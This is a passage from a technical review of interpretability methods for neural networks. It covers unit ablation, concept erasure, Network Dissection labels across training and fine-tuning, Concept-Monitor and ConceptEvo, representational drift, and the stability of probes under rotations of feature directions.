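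A network's output does sometimes depend on information that can be read from its activations. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read the number of stones in an image from a model's activations. The researchers then hid the patches of one to five black stones from the later computation, expecting the model's count to fall by the same number, and concluded that the count depends on these patches. However, hiding a patch removes all the model's information about that stone, so the test is weaker evidence that the model uses the particular features the probe found.

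### Switching off units in a scene classifier

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scenes. They labelled the 512 units of its last convolutional layer much as in Network Dissection, but used a segmentation model to outline the concepts. Then they set the output of chosen units to zero, without retraining the network.

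For each class, they measured how well the network could tell its images from those of all other classes, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50 percent. They ranked the units by how much switching off each one alone lowered accuracy on the class. To avoid inflating the result, they ranked units on training images and tested the effect of switching off groups of them on other images. For "ski resort", the four most important units had the labels "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree". Switching off all four lowered accuracy on the class from 81.4 to 64.0 percent.

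| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for "ski resort" | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes showed the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered average accuracy to 53.0 percent, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

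This is strong evidence that the network relies on a few units for each class. It is weaker evidence about concepts, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy and looked at their labels afterwards. The "snow" unit clearly matters for recognizing ski resorts, but perhaps partly because it also responds to other things. They did find that units important to many classes tended to match their labelled concepts better than units important to one class or none.

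### Selective units and important units

Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had questioned whether researchers should pay so much attention to units with a clear preference. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its mean activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest its mean activation on all other classes. A unit with means of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. They switched off units one at a time and checked whether the more selective ones did more damage to overall performance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for ten classes of small photographs, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units again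 did no more damage than removing others.

Class selectivity is different from concept selectivity, which Morcos and colleagues did not test. A unit that responds only to fur would be active for many ImageNet classes, so its class selectivity could be low even if it detected fur very well.

Their measure of importance also misses damage to individual classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched off a unit that responded to beds in a scene-trained AlexNet. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and 15 on "bedroom". Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. Removing any one unit in the layers they examined lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the conv5 units, it lowered accuracy on some class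 by over 10 points.

These drops were probably not mostly noise. The largest of 365 changes will often be large by chance, but noise should also have produced similarly large gains, and the gains were slight. The most damaged classes also made sense given what the units responded to.

When all classes have equally many test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops in each class. Suppose removing unit A lowers accuracy by 20 points on one of 365 classes and has no effect on the others, while removing unit B lowers it by half a point on every class. Overall accuracy falls by about 0.05 points without A and 0.5 points without B. Unit B therefore looks about nine times as important, even though removing it barely affects any one class and removing A might make a class unusable.

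Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units. They also found that a unit's selectivity predicted fairly well the largest drop in accuracy that removing it caused on any single class. A unit's IoU with its best concept predicted this drop less well, which they attribute to concepts contributing to many classes. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the single-class result is the relevant one for explaining why a network recognises bedrooms.

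Removing units from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks didn't need to learn selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse. A network may therefore depend on its bed unit even though another network could recognise bedrooms equally well without one.

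### Adding and removing objects in generated images

Bau and colleagues also tested units in generative adversarial networks, where the effect of removing a concept is visible in the generated images. These networks turn random numbers into pictures and are trained against a second network that learns to tell their pictures from real photographs. In a generator of church scenes, the team switched off the 20 units of one layer that best matched trees. Over 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had covered the buildings.

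This experiment tests the labels more directly than the ski resort one, because the team chose the units by their labels before measuring the effect. They also set 20 "door" units to high values at different positions. Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially in place of windows, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. The effect of these units therefore depends on what the rest of the network represents at that position.

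Nearly half of the tree area survived the removal, and some objects are even harder to remove. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), switching off 20 of 512 units in a generator of conference rooms made chairs and tables smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. The paper suggests that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs. Another possible explanation is that units outside the chosen 20 can also draw chairs.

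### Erasing a concept from activations or from pixels

When a concept is spread over many units, removing it means removing a direction from the network's activations. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) did this in CLIP, a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19. They made concept vectors by passing captions such as "a photo of a wheel" through CLIP's text network, and used linear maps to translate between CLIP's activations and those of the other two networks. They then erased concepts from the activations just before the final classification step and checked whether the predicted class changed.

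Subtracting one concept from a network's activations also changes the scores of concepts whose vectors overlap with it. Suppose "sea" has the vector (1, 0), "beach" has (0.6, 0.8), and an image's activations are (2, 1), so that it scores 2 on both concepts. Subtracting the sea component leaves (0, 1), which lowers the sea score to 0 but also lowers the beach score to 0.8. One method that Canizales and colleagues used instead makes the smallest change that sets "sea" to 0 and keeps "beach" at 2, which gives (0, 2.5). This moves the activations by 2.5 instead of 2, perhaps further from the activations that occurred in training. Another method, LEACE, uses labelled examples to find a small change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

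The team also erased concepts from the images. They selected sets of concepts whose removal from the activations changed the prediction, such as "sea" and "freight" for a ship or "driver" and "parking" for a car. An image-editing model then replaced the corresponding areas, usually with white, but for some ships it replaced the sea with dirt or grass. The classifiers still assigned 96 percent of the edited images to the original class. The erased concepts were still positively present in the activations, and the team concluded that vision networks can infer a concept from its context, so that a ship would suggest the sea even when it is on grass.

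A simpler explanation may be that CLIP's vector for "sea" points partly towards ships, because CLIP learned from photographs and captions in which ships and the sea often appear together. A ship on a white background would then score positively on "sea" even if the network represented no water. The experiment doesn't rule this out. On either explanation, deleting a concept's pixels does not reliably remove it from the activations, so an unchanged prediction after such an edit is weak evidence that the network ignores the concept.

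### Why removal tests can mislead

If two units detect snow and the network needs only one of them, switching off one has no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the concept. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that such backup units can make single-unit tests misleading. Removing several units helps with this problem. When Zhou and colleagues removed the most damaging conv5 units for a class, accuracy on that class fell by an average of 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten, while removing random units had little effect.

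For the same reason, Canizales and colleagues searched for the smallest sets of concepts whose joint removal changes a prediction. The number of possible sets grows quickly, since 300 concepts already form 44,850 pairs. The sets they found depended on the removal method. With LEACE, erasing the single concept "civic" (presumably the car model) changed the ResNet's prediction for 88 percent of the car photographs. With the method that preserves the other concepts' scores, the most widely applicable set contained six concepts and changed the prediction for 19 percent of the photographs.

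Removing a concept can also put the network in a state that never occurs with real images, so that the output changes for reasons unrelated to the concept. Canizales and colleagues tried a third method, SPLiCE, which rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the unwanted ones. In the VGG-19, the rewriting often changed the prediction before they had removed any concept, so they dropped the method for that network. The value used to neutralize a unit also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero.

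A more natural replacement is the activation from a matching image without the concept. But someone has to make that image, and *What is Missing?* (2026) points out that whatever fills the space left by the concept may introduce new concepts.

The result of removing a concept also depends on the layer and position where it is removed. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, paired images with versions that lacked a visual cue, such as the water behind a bird. At each layer, they replaced only the activations at the cue's original position with those from the paired image, and measured how much of the cue's effect this removed. If deleting the cue from the image lowers a class score from 8 to 4, and replacing the activations lowers it to 5, the replacement removes three-quarters of the cue's effect. In 86 to 93 percent of cases, this share eventually fell to a low level and stayed there,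 typically from about 60 percent of the way through the network. The cue still affected the prediction, but its influence had spread to other positions. Someone who tested only the late layers at the cue's original position would wrongly conclude that the network had ignored it.

Finally, removing a concept may leave part of it in place or damage other concepts. After Canizales and colleagues erased "horns" for the ResNet, the strength of "horns" measured with a separately fitted concept vector was still 0.42, down from 0.65, and the measured strength of "wings" had fallen from 0.18 to 0.14. Removing units also has side effects. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing 10 or 25 percent of the filters in a layer of a VGG-19 made the network better at some classes. A drop in a class score is therefore stronger evidence that the network uses a concept if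 removing random units or directions of similar size has little effect, and if unrelated concepts stay readable.

### Readable but unused after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change whether a network uses a concept without changing how readable the concept is. For example, when engineers freeze the early layers and train only the later ones, the frozen layers compute the same activations as before, so every unit label, concept vector and probe score there stays the same. But in the notation above, w changes. If w · v for "dog" falls from 1.5 to 0, the network has stopped using "dog", and no probe on the frozen layers can detect the change. Canizales and colleagues trained only the last layer of their ResNet-18 on the new classes, so any change in how it uses "wheel" or "sea" must be in that layer.

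Fine-tuning all of a network's layers can change both which concepts probes can read from it and which ones it uses. Huang and Chang examined their counting network only after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning caused the mismatch between what probes could read and what the network used.

To show that a network stopped using a concept, researchers would have to remove the concept at both checkpoints and compare the effects. This is hard in the running AlexNet example because the outputs differ. Removing "dog" might lower the score on "beagle" by 20 points before fine-tuning and the score on "pasture" by 5 points afterwards. This wouldn't show that the network relied on "dog" a quarter as much, because a dog is weaker evidence of a pasture than of a beagle.

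## Following labelled units through training and fine-tuning

Labelling every unit at two checkpoints and seeing which labels changed is much easier than removing a concept from both and comparing the effects. Zhou and colleagues compared labels in this way for AlexNet, while it learned from scratch and while they fine-tuned it for a new task.

### Labels during a first training run

In the first experiment, researchers saved copies of an AlexNet as it learned to classify 205 kinds of scenes from random starting weights, and ran Network Dissection on conv5 in each copy. Detectors of objects and object parts began to appear at about 10,000 iterations. At 256 images per iteration, that is roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training images, early in a run of 300,000 iterations. A few units became detectors sooner, including one that detected snowy mountains at iteration 2,446.

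Some units changed labels. For example, two units first detected roads, but one later detected cars and the other airplanes. Cars stand on roads, and runways look like roads, so these units may have first responded to the surroundings and then narrowed to the object. But a unit with a new label may still respond to the old concept, because Network Dissection reports only the concept with the highest IoU. If a unit's IoU with "road" stays at 0.06 while its IoU with "car" rises from 0.03 to 0.08, its label changes from "road" to "car" even though it matches roads as well as before.

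### Fine-tuning AlexNet in both directions

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a network trained on ImageNet to Places365, and a network trained on Places to ImageNet. They compared the labels of the 256 conv5 units before and after fine-tuning.

| Direction | Units that kept their label | Units with a new label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet to Places | 139 (54%) | 117 |
| Places to ImageNet | 135 (53%) | 121 |

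Many of the units' new labels suited the new task. When a network trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on Places, two dog units became detectors of horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures and corrals. When a network trained on Places was fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has many images of dogs, several units became dog detectors. The number of different object detectors first fell and then kept rising during fine-tuning on Places, but slowly declined during fine-tuning on ImageNet.

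Units didn't always switch directly from one label to the other. The unit for white dogs had the labels "white" and "crystalline" before it settled on "waterfall". A unit in the other network went from "hair" to "dog" early on.

Zhou and colleagues also sorted the 117 changed units in the first experiment by what the old and new concepts had in common. The concepts had a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31, similar colours in 18 and a similar type of object in 13. The other 8 showed no clear pattern. This suggests that fine-tuning often adapts an existing feature instead of building a new one, which would help explain why the fine-tuned network learned faster than one trained from scratch. But the evidence is weak, because Zhou and colleagues give no rule for judging similarity and no comparison with randomly paired concepts. With four kinds of resemblance to choose from, many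 unrelated pairs would probably have something in common.

### What 139 of 256 means

The two groups add up to 256, so the count includes every unit in the layer. Zhou and colleagues mention no IoU cut-off for it. Every unit has a highest-scoring concept, even if its score is far below the 0.04 required of a detector, so the count probably includes units whose labels mean very little.

This could shift the result in either direction. Suppose 156 of the units were detectors and 100 were not. If 30 of the 100 weak labels stayed the same, 109 of the 156 detectors kept theirs, or 70 percent. If 60 weak labels stayed the same, only 79 detectors kept theirs, or 51 percent.

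Zhou and colleagues give no chance baseline either, but we can estimate one roughly. If fine-tuning had reassigned the labels at random, the expected share of units keeping their label would be the sum, over all concepts, of the concept's share of units before fine-tuning times its share after. With 50 equally common labels, this is 50 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.02, or about 5 of 256 units. Even if "dog" made up a quarter of the labels at both checkpoints, it would add only about 6 percentage points. Far more units therefore kept their labels than chance would explain.

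The more important missing baseline is a network that continues training on its old task. Some of its labels would change too, because the weights keep changing and many units have two concepts with nearly equal scores. Without this comparison, we can't tell how many of the 117 changes came from learning scenes. The experiment also has only one run in each direction.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, provide a partial substitute. They repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights from a ResNet-50, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network on ImageNet. This changed the network drastically but left the task and the number of units the same. They counted only units with an IoU above 0.05.

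After Frankle and Bau removed 89 percent of the weights, nearly 80 percent of the original detectors still passed the cut-off, and about 70 percent of these kept the same concept. So roughly 55 percent of the original detectors kept their label, almost the same as in the AlexNet experiments. The match is probably a coincidence, since the networks and procedures differ so much. But the pruning result shows that nearly half of a network's detectors can lose or change their labels even when the task stays the same. Frankle and Bau repeated the experiment from three random initialisations, with similar results.

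A unit's label also depends on the probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label the same 123 units of a scene classifier on two different parts of Broden. Sixty units received very different labels, including one that was "pool table" on the first part and "horse" on the second. Zhou and colleagues used the same probe dataset at both checkpoints, so a difference in datasets did not directly cause any of their 117 changes. But another dataset could have put different units among the 117.

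The resampling method of Yan and colleagues can account for some of this uncertainty. They relabel a unit on 100 resampled datasets, then list its most frequent labels until the list covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. Someone comparing checkpoints could count a unit as changed only if its lists from the two checkpoints have no label in common. This would filter out many label changes caused by near-ties, but not the effect of concepts missing from the probe dataset.

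### Concept-Monitor: placing units among words

Counting changed labels treats a switch from "dog" to "cat" the same as a switch from "dog" to "waterfall". Concept-Monitor, the tool that Khan and colleagues built, instead gives each unit a position in a space of word meanings. At each snapshot, it scores how well every word in a list describes a unit, usually with CLIP-Dissect. It then takes the vectors that CLIP's text network assigns to the words, f(w_i), and averages them with weights that depend on the scores s_i:

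u = Σ_i λ_i f(w_i), where λ_i = e^(s_i/T) / Σ_j e^(s_j/T).

The constant T determines how much more weight the best-scoring words get than the rest. Suppose a unit scores 0.30 for "dog" and 0.28 for "cat", and all other words have negligible weight. With T = 0.01, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. With T = 0.1, they are 0.55 and 0.45. If the two scores later swap, the unit's label changes from "dog" to "cat", but its position moves only part of the way between the two words, which are probably close together in CLIP's space.

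Khan and colleagues also measure how well a layer's units cover a list of "anchor" words, normally all of Broden's labels. The anchor distance is the average distance from each anchor to its nearest unit, so a low value means that most words on the list have a unit nearby.

Khan and colleagues used the tool to follow a ResNet-18 as it learned to recognise scenes over 40 epochs. After the first epoch, the units in the last group of layers clustered around texture words, such as "zigzagged", and none of them detected objects or scenes. The units then spread out, and two of the three that the researchers tracked individually kept their positions for the last 30 epochs.

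This seems to conflict with the AlexNet snapshots, in which Zhou and colleagues found no sign that conv5 units detected textures or materials before objects. The labelling method probably doesn't explain the difference, since Khan and colleagues saw the same pattern with Network Dissection and MILAN, but timing may. Their first snapshot came after about 1,400 iterations, whereas AlexNet's object detectors began to appear at about 10,000. The architectures also differ, so some networks may go through a texture stage while others don't.

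When Khan and colleagues trained the same network with too high a learning rate, its units never spread out. The final anchor distance was 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the properly trained network. The accuracy of 3 percent would have revealed the failure anyway, but the units' positions also show how training failed.

They then added the anchor distance to the training loss to encourage variety. In a ResNet-18, this raised accuracy from 47.5 to 48.3 percent and the number of interpretable units from about 106 to 148. In a ResNet-50, the anchor distance also improved, from 0.31 to 0.27, but accuracy barely changed and the number of interpretable units fell from about 544 to 361. A layer can therefore cover more concepts even when fewer of its units have a clear label.

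Concept-Monitor can also show how the training procedure affects units. Khan and colleagues compared a normally trained classifier of small photographs with one trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. In its last group of layers, the resistant network had 30 colour units, compared with 2 in the normal one. It had 1 dog unit, 3 car units and 3 cat units, compared with 15, 11 and 10 in the normal one. The resistant network was also less accurate on unaltered images, and Khan and colleagues suggest that losing these high-level detectors may be part of the reason.

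### Changes in a layer's concepts after fine-tuning

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The number of units with object and scene labels fell, while the number with texture and material labels stayed the same or rose. This makes sense, because the disease shows up as dots and patterns. However, Broden has no labels for signs of eye disease, so a unit that detects a particular kind of lesion could at best be labelled a texture detector. The average distance between the units' positions fell from 0.735 to 0.726, a change of about 1 percent that is hard to interpret without repeated runs.

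Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *From Colors to Classes*, using CLIP-Dissect to label units in three vision transformers before and after fine-tuning. The two fine-tuning tasks were distinguishing 200 bird species and distinguishing eight types of blood cells. In each layer, the researchers kept only the units whose label scored above the layer's average, usually a little over 300 of 768, and counted the different labels among them.

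Fine-tuning generally reduced the number of different labels in the late layers. After fine-tuning on blood cells, labels for colours and textures became more common, and labels for objects, activities and natural things became less common. After fine-tuning on birds, colour labels also increased, but labels for natural things, the category that includes birds, increased only slightly on average, although they increased a lot in the late layers of CLIP's image network. DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, changed least and was the most accurate on birds, presumably because it already had useful features.

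Dorszewski and colleagues describe the missing concepts as "forgotten" and suggest a link to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one. But a label can disappear from a layer because its unit now matches another word slightly better, or because its score drops below the average, and in either case the network may still recognise the concept. Dorszewski and colleagues tested the fine-tuned networks only on the new tasks, so their results don't show whether any old ability was lost.

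### ConceptEvo: placing units by the images that activate them

ConceptEvo, which Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, also places units from different snapshots in one space, but doesn't need a list of words. It assumes that two units detect similar things if the same images activate them strongly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a well-trained base network and find the ten images that activate each unit most.
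2. Pair units that share some of these images, and give each unit a vector of 30 numbers. Adjust the vectors so that paired units have a large inner product and randomly paired units a small one.
3. Give each image a vector too, chosen so that the average over a unit's ten images is close to the unit's own vector.
4. For any unit in another network or snapshot, find its ten images and average their vectors.

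Only the last step has to be repeated for each new snapshot. That step took less than an hour, while one epoch of training a ConvNeXt took about an hour and a half, so engineers can run it during training.

If four of a unit's top ten images are replaced between snapshots, its position moves by four-tenths of the difference between the average vector of the four new images and that of the four old ones. Changes in its response to other images have no effect, so the method, like human ratings based on a unit's top images, can miss that the unit also responds to other things.

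Park and colleagues tested the space on 260 online workers. In each task, a worker saw image patches for six units, five that the method had grouped together and one chosen at random, and selected those that seemed to belong together. Agreement with the method, measured as area under a curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), was 0.90 for groups from the base network and 0.86 for groups that mixed networks and epochs. So people usually see similarities between units that are close together in the space, even if the units come from different snapshots. The study did not test the paths of individual units, so it is only indirect evidence that a unit's movement reflects a change in its concept.

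A second part of ConceptEvo estimates which changes matter for a class. Let Z(x) be a layer's activations for image x at the earlier snapshot, and ΔZ_n(x) the change in unit n's activation map by the later one, with zeros for all other units. If h_c computes the score for class c from the layer's activations, then

S_n(x) = ∇h_c(Z(x)) · ΔZ_n(x)

is the TCAV derivative with the unit's change in place of a concept vector. As in TCAV, the importance of the change is the share of the class's images for which S_n(x) is positive. In a VGG16, one unit changed from orange circles to hands, and this change had an importance of 0.92 for "bow tie". Over 70 percent of the bow tie photographs show a person wearing one.

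To check these scores, Park and colleagues reversed the changes in 100 classes. They divided each layer's units into four equal groups by importance, restored one group's old activations while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and measured accuracy. Reversing the most important quarter lowered accuracy the most, and reversing the least important quarter sometimes raised it. The effect of reversing a random quarter fell between those of the second and third groups. The random comparison is useful because combining old activations with later layers that have since adapted could itself lower accuracy.

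In *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) tracked the importance of concepts instead of units. In the original GoogleNet, a tiger's colours and the blurry background had similar importance for the class "tiger". After they fine-tuned it on images of tiger-related concepts, the network relied more on the tiger, and its accuracy stayed similar.

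### Spotting failures during training

Park and colleagues deliberately trained three networks with learning rates that were too high. They measured the variety of concepts by the differential entropy of the units' positions. This entropy is higher when the units are more spread out, and it can be negative.

| Network | Learning rate used (recommended) | Entropy during training | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
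| VGG16 | 0.05 (0.01) | 1.89 at epoch 3, 1.48 at epoch 12, −1.80 at epoch 13 | No recovery in 40 more epochs |
| ConvNeXt | 0.02 (0.004) | 1.83 at epoch 13, 1.52 at epoch 16 | Very low accuracy |
| InceptionV3 | 1.5 (0.045) | 1.82 at epoch 4, 1.32 at epoch 70, 1.80 at epoch 100 | Accuracy fell, then recovered |

By contrast, entropy rose from 1.10 to 2.09 in a VGG16 with the recommended rate. In the failing VGG16, units began to lose their concepts before accuracy reached zero, and almost all units in the last convolutional layer came to respond to image backgrounds. An engineer who saw this could stop the run early to save computing time.

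Park and colleagues suggest that such displays can also help decide whether a struggling network will recover. Entropy alone doesn't seem to be enough. InceptionV3 recovered from an entropy of 1.32, but they judged the ConvNeXt unlikely to recover even though its entropy was higher, at 1.52. They relied partly on the plots, which showed that InceptionV3 still had many different concepts at its lowest point.

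They also claim that concepts change more slowly in overfitted networks, which memorise their training images instead of learning general patterns, but the support for this is weaker. They produced overfitting by removing safeguards from a VGG16 and a ConvNeXt, and measured how far units moved while training accuracy rose from about 25 to 50 percent and from 50 to 75 percent. In the second interval, units in the overfitted VGG16 moved 39 percent less than in the normal one. The difference was only 7 percent in the first interval, and about 1 and 5 percent in the ConvNeXt's two intervals. They also compared movement over equal gains in accuracy, not over equal numbers of epochs. A network that memorises quickly may need fewer epochs for the same gain, so its units could move less in total without moving more slowly.

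### When units swap concepts

These tools can show what an individual unit turns into, but what happens to a unit can differ from what happens to a concept. Suppose a layer has two units, A for "dog" and B for "grass", and compare two possible outcomes of fine-tuning.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Units that kept their label | Different concepts in the layer | Old concepts still present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
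| Before | dog | grass | – | 2 | – |
| After a swap | grass | dog | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| After a replacement | waterfall | car | 0% | 2 | 0 |

If units A and B swap concepts, unit-level retention is 0 percent, but the layer still detects both concepts. The network's output can also stay the same if the next layer's weights swap too. For example, suppose a photograph activates A at 3 and B at 1, and the next layer gives them weights of 2 and −1. The result is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. After both swaps, the activations are 1 and 3 and the weights are −1 and 2, so the result is still −1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 5.

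Neither the retention rate nor the number of concepts distinguishes a swap from a replacement. That requires the lists of concepts, which Zhou and colleagues don't report for their fine-tuned networks. Khan and colleagues' anchor distance and Park and colleagues' entropy have the same limitation, because neither depends on which unit occupies which position. They therefore measure a layer's overall variety well but don't show which concepts survived.

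An exact swap is unlikely in practice, but there is good evidence that concepts move between units. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports that when language models retrain after losing the units for a concept, such as place names, the concept moves to units that previously captured similar ones. These units then respond to both concepts. If each unit has only one label, such a unit could appear unchanged even though it had taken on a second concept.

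The clearest case is *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), which followed 169 elements of the Python programming language. For each element, such as the keyword "for", Wilam identified the 5 percent of the model's 147,456 units of the kind studied that responded to it most. Measuring the same checkpoint twice with different prompts gave sets that overlapped by 84 percent, so about 16 percent of a set would seem to change even if the model stayed the same. The AlexNet count lacks this kind of noise baseline.

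Near the end of training, the sets' turnover over 20,000 to 30,000 steps was still about 30 percentage points above this baseline, and none of the 169 sets had settled. Yet linear probes detected the elements with over 99 percent accuracy at each of the three checkpoints tested. For 16 elements, Wilam could measure how well the model predicted the tokens that Python's grammar requires or suggests next. These predictions mostly stopped improving after the first 4 percent of training.

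Wilam then removed units to check whether the function had really moved. At the end of training, removing the current set for an element raised the prediction loss by 0.40 more than removing a random set did, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the right token by about two-thirds. Removing the set found at the 4 percent mark raised the loss by only 0.14 more than removing a random set, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Of the units in that earlier set, 14 percent were still in the current one.

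This drift occurred during pre-training at a constant learning rate, and fine-tuning may cause less. When the learning rate declined in a separate final phase, turnover slowed for all 169 elements, though the training data changed at the same time. Even so, a unit-by-unit comparison of two checkpoints would have seemed to show that the model had lost many concepts, while its predictions stayed about the same. To avoid this error, researchers need to identify concepts by something other than the unit, such as a direction fitted anew at each checkpoint or a dictionary that both checkpoints share.

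Some of the apparent losses were also temporary. Of the units that left an element's set, 57 percent returned at a later checkpoint, compared with 17 percent of similar units that were outside the set at the same time. The median absence was 10,000 steps, so which units seem lost depends partly on when the researcher saves the second checkpoint.

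## Why concept scores do not add up to an amount of knowledge retained

A concept can move from one unit to another during fine-tuning without any loss. It can also spread over several units, and then it may no longer appear in any unit's label.

### A rotation that loses half the detectors

Suppose a probe dataset has 100 positions, with dogs on 10, grass on 10 others and nothing on the remaining 80. Before fine-tuning, one unit has an activation of 1 on every dog position and 0 elsewhere, and a second unit does the same for grass. Fine-tuning replaces them with two mixtures,

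u₁ = (dog + grass)/√2 and u₂ = (grass − dog)/√2,

and changes the next layer's weights so that they undo the mixing.

| Positions | Dog unit | Grass unit | u₁ | u₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 with a dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 10 with grass | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 80 empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a unit's mask covers the positions where its activation exceeds 0.5, and the unit is a detector if its IoU with a concept exceeds 0.6. Before fine-tuning, both units have an IoU of 1 with their concept. Afterwards, the mask of u₁ covers 20 positions, of which 10 show a dog, so its IoU with "dog" is 10/20 = 0.5. Its IoU with "grass" is also 0.5, so it is not a detector of either concept. The mask of u₂ covers exactly the grass positions, so its IoU with "grass" is 1. The number of detectors has fallen from two to one, and no unit is a detector of "dog".

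Yet (u₁ − u₂)/√2 equals "dog" at every position, so a linear probe fitted at the later checkpoint could read the concept perfectly. The output hasn't changed either. If a class score was 2 × dog − grass, the next layer can now compute it as (u₁ − 3u₂)/√2, which is still 2 on dog positions and −1 on grass. Even if the layer replaced negative activations with zero, as many layers do, √2(u₁ − u₂) would equal "dog".

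With Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, however, u₁ would count as a detector, with "dog" and "grass" tied for its label. The number of unique detectors would then be either one or two, depending on how the software broke the tie.

Zhou and colleagues wrote that interpretability has to be measured separately from discriminative power, citing the 80 percent drop in detectors after a random rotation. On this view, losing the "dog" detector is a real change in how the network arranges its knowledge. That seems right, but it means that the number of detectors can't also measure how much the network knows.

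Not every rotation is harmless. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting as rotations and rescalings of feature vectors, where the vector φᵢ gives the direction and strength with which a layer represents feature i. They measure how far a feature has its direction to itself by its allocated capacity,

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)².

In the example, the vectors for "dog" and "grass" turn together and stay perpendicular, so both capacities remain 1. If only "dog" had turned towards "grass", to (0.8, 0.6), while "grass" stayed at (0, 1), the capacity of "dog" would be 1/(1 + 0.6²), or about 0.74.

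In the two-unit case, dividing the first coordinate by 0.8 still gives "dog" exactly, although it amplifies any noise by a quarter. Masip and colleagues' claim that later layers cannot recover lost capacity is therefore too strong for this case. A linear readout cannot avoid the loss when a feature's vector is a linear combination of the other features' vectors, which must happen for some features once a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

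### Frozen and refitted readouts

If directions can turn, a researcher has to decide whether to keep the old probe or fit a new one. In the two-unit example, the old "dog" probe reads the first coordinate, which is now u₁, and gives dogs and grass the same score. The measured drop depends on the metric. The probe's IoU has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but its AUC (the chance that a random dog position scores higher than a random other position, counting ties as half) has fallen only from 1 to 0.94, because 80 of the 90 other positions are empty. On test images without grass, the AUC would still be 1.

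A frozen probe can therefore still work after a large rotation, and this also happens in real models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) takes probes trained on four base models to separate safe from unsafe prompts, and applies them unchanged to two successors of each. Although the safety direction had rotated, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 in the distilled successors, which learned from another model's outputs, and by between −0.006 and +0.027 in the instruction-tuned ones. So rotation sometimes does not lower a frozen probe's score. Probes refitted on the successors scored higher in all eight cases than the original probes had on the base models, so refitting would have suggested a gain where the frozen probes mostly suggested no change.

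Other results are less reassuring. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses probes that predict from a model's activations whether it will do a task correctly. One type, trained at step 200,000 of pre-training, still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. Another type, built with LoRA (a method that trains small additions to a model's weights), fell from 0.67 to 0.56 when applied to later checkpoints. The paper concludes from the first type that the link between activations and correctness is an invariant property of the architecture, but the second type's decline suggests that the stability depends at least partly on the probe. For images, Filus and colleagues found that many concepts that seemed deleted when measured with a frozen sparse autoencoder reappeared after a linear translation fitted on old-task data.

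Refitting avoids these false alarms, but the new probe can learn things that the network doesn't represent in any useful sense. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that gave every distinct word a random tag. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag.

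| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference ("selectivity") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

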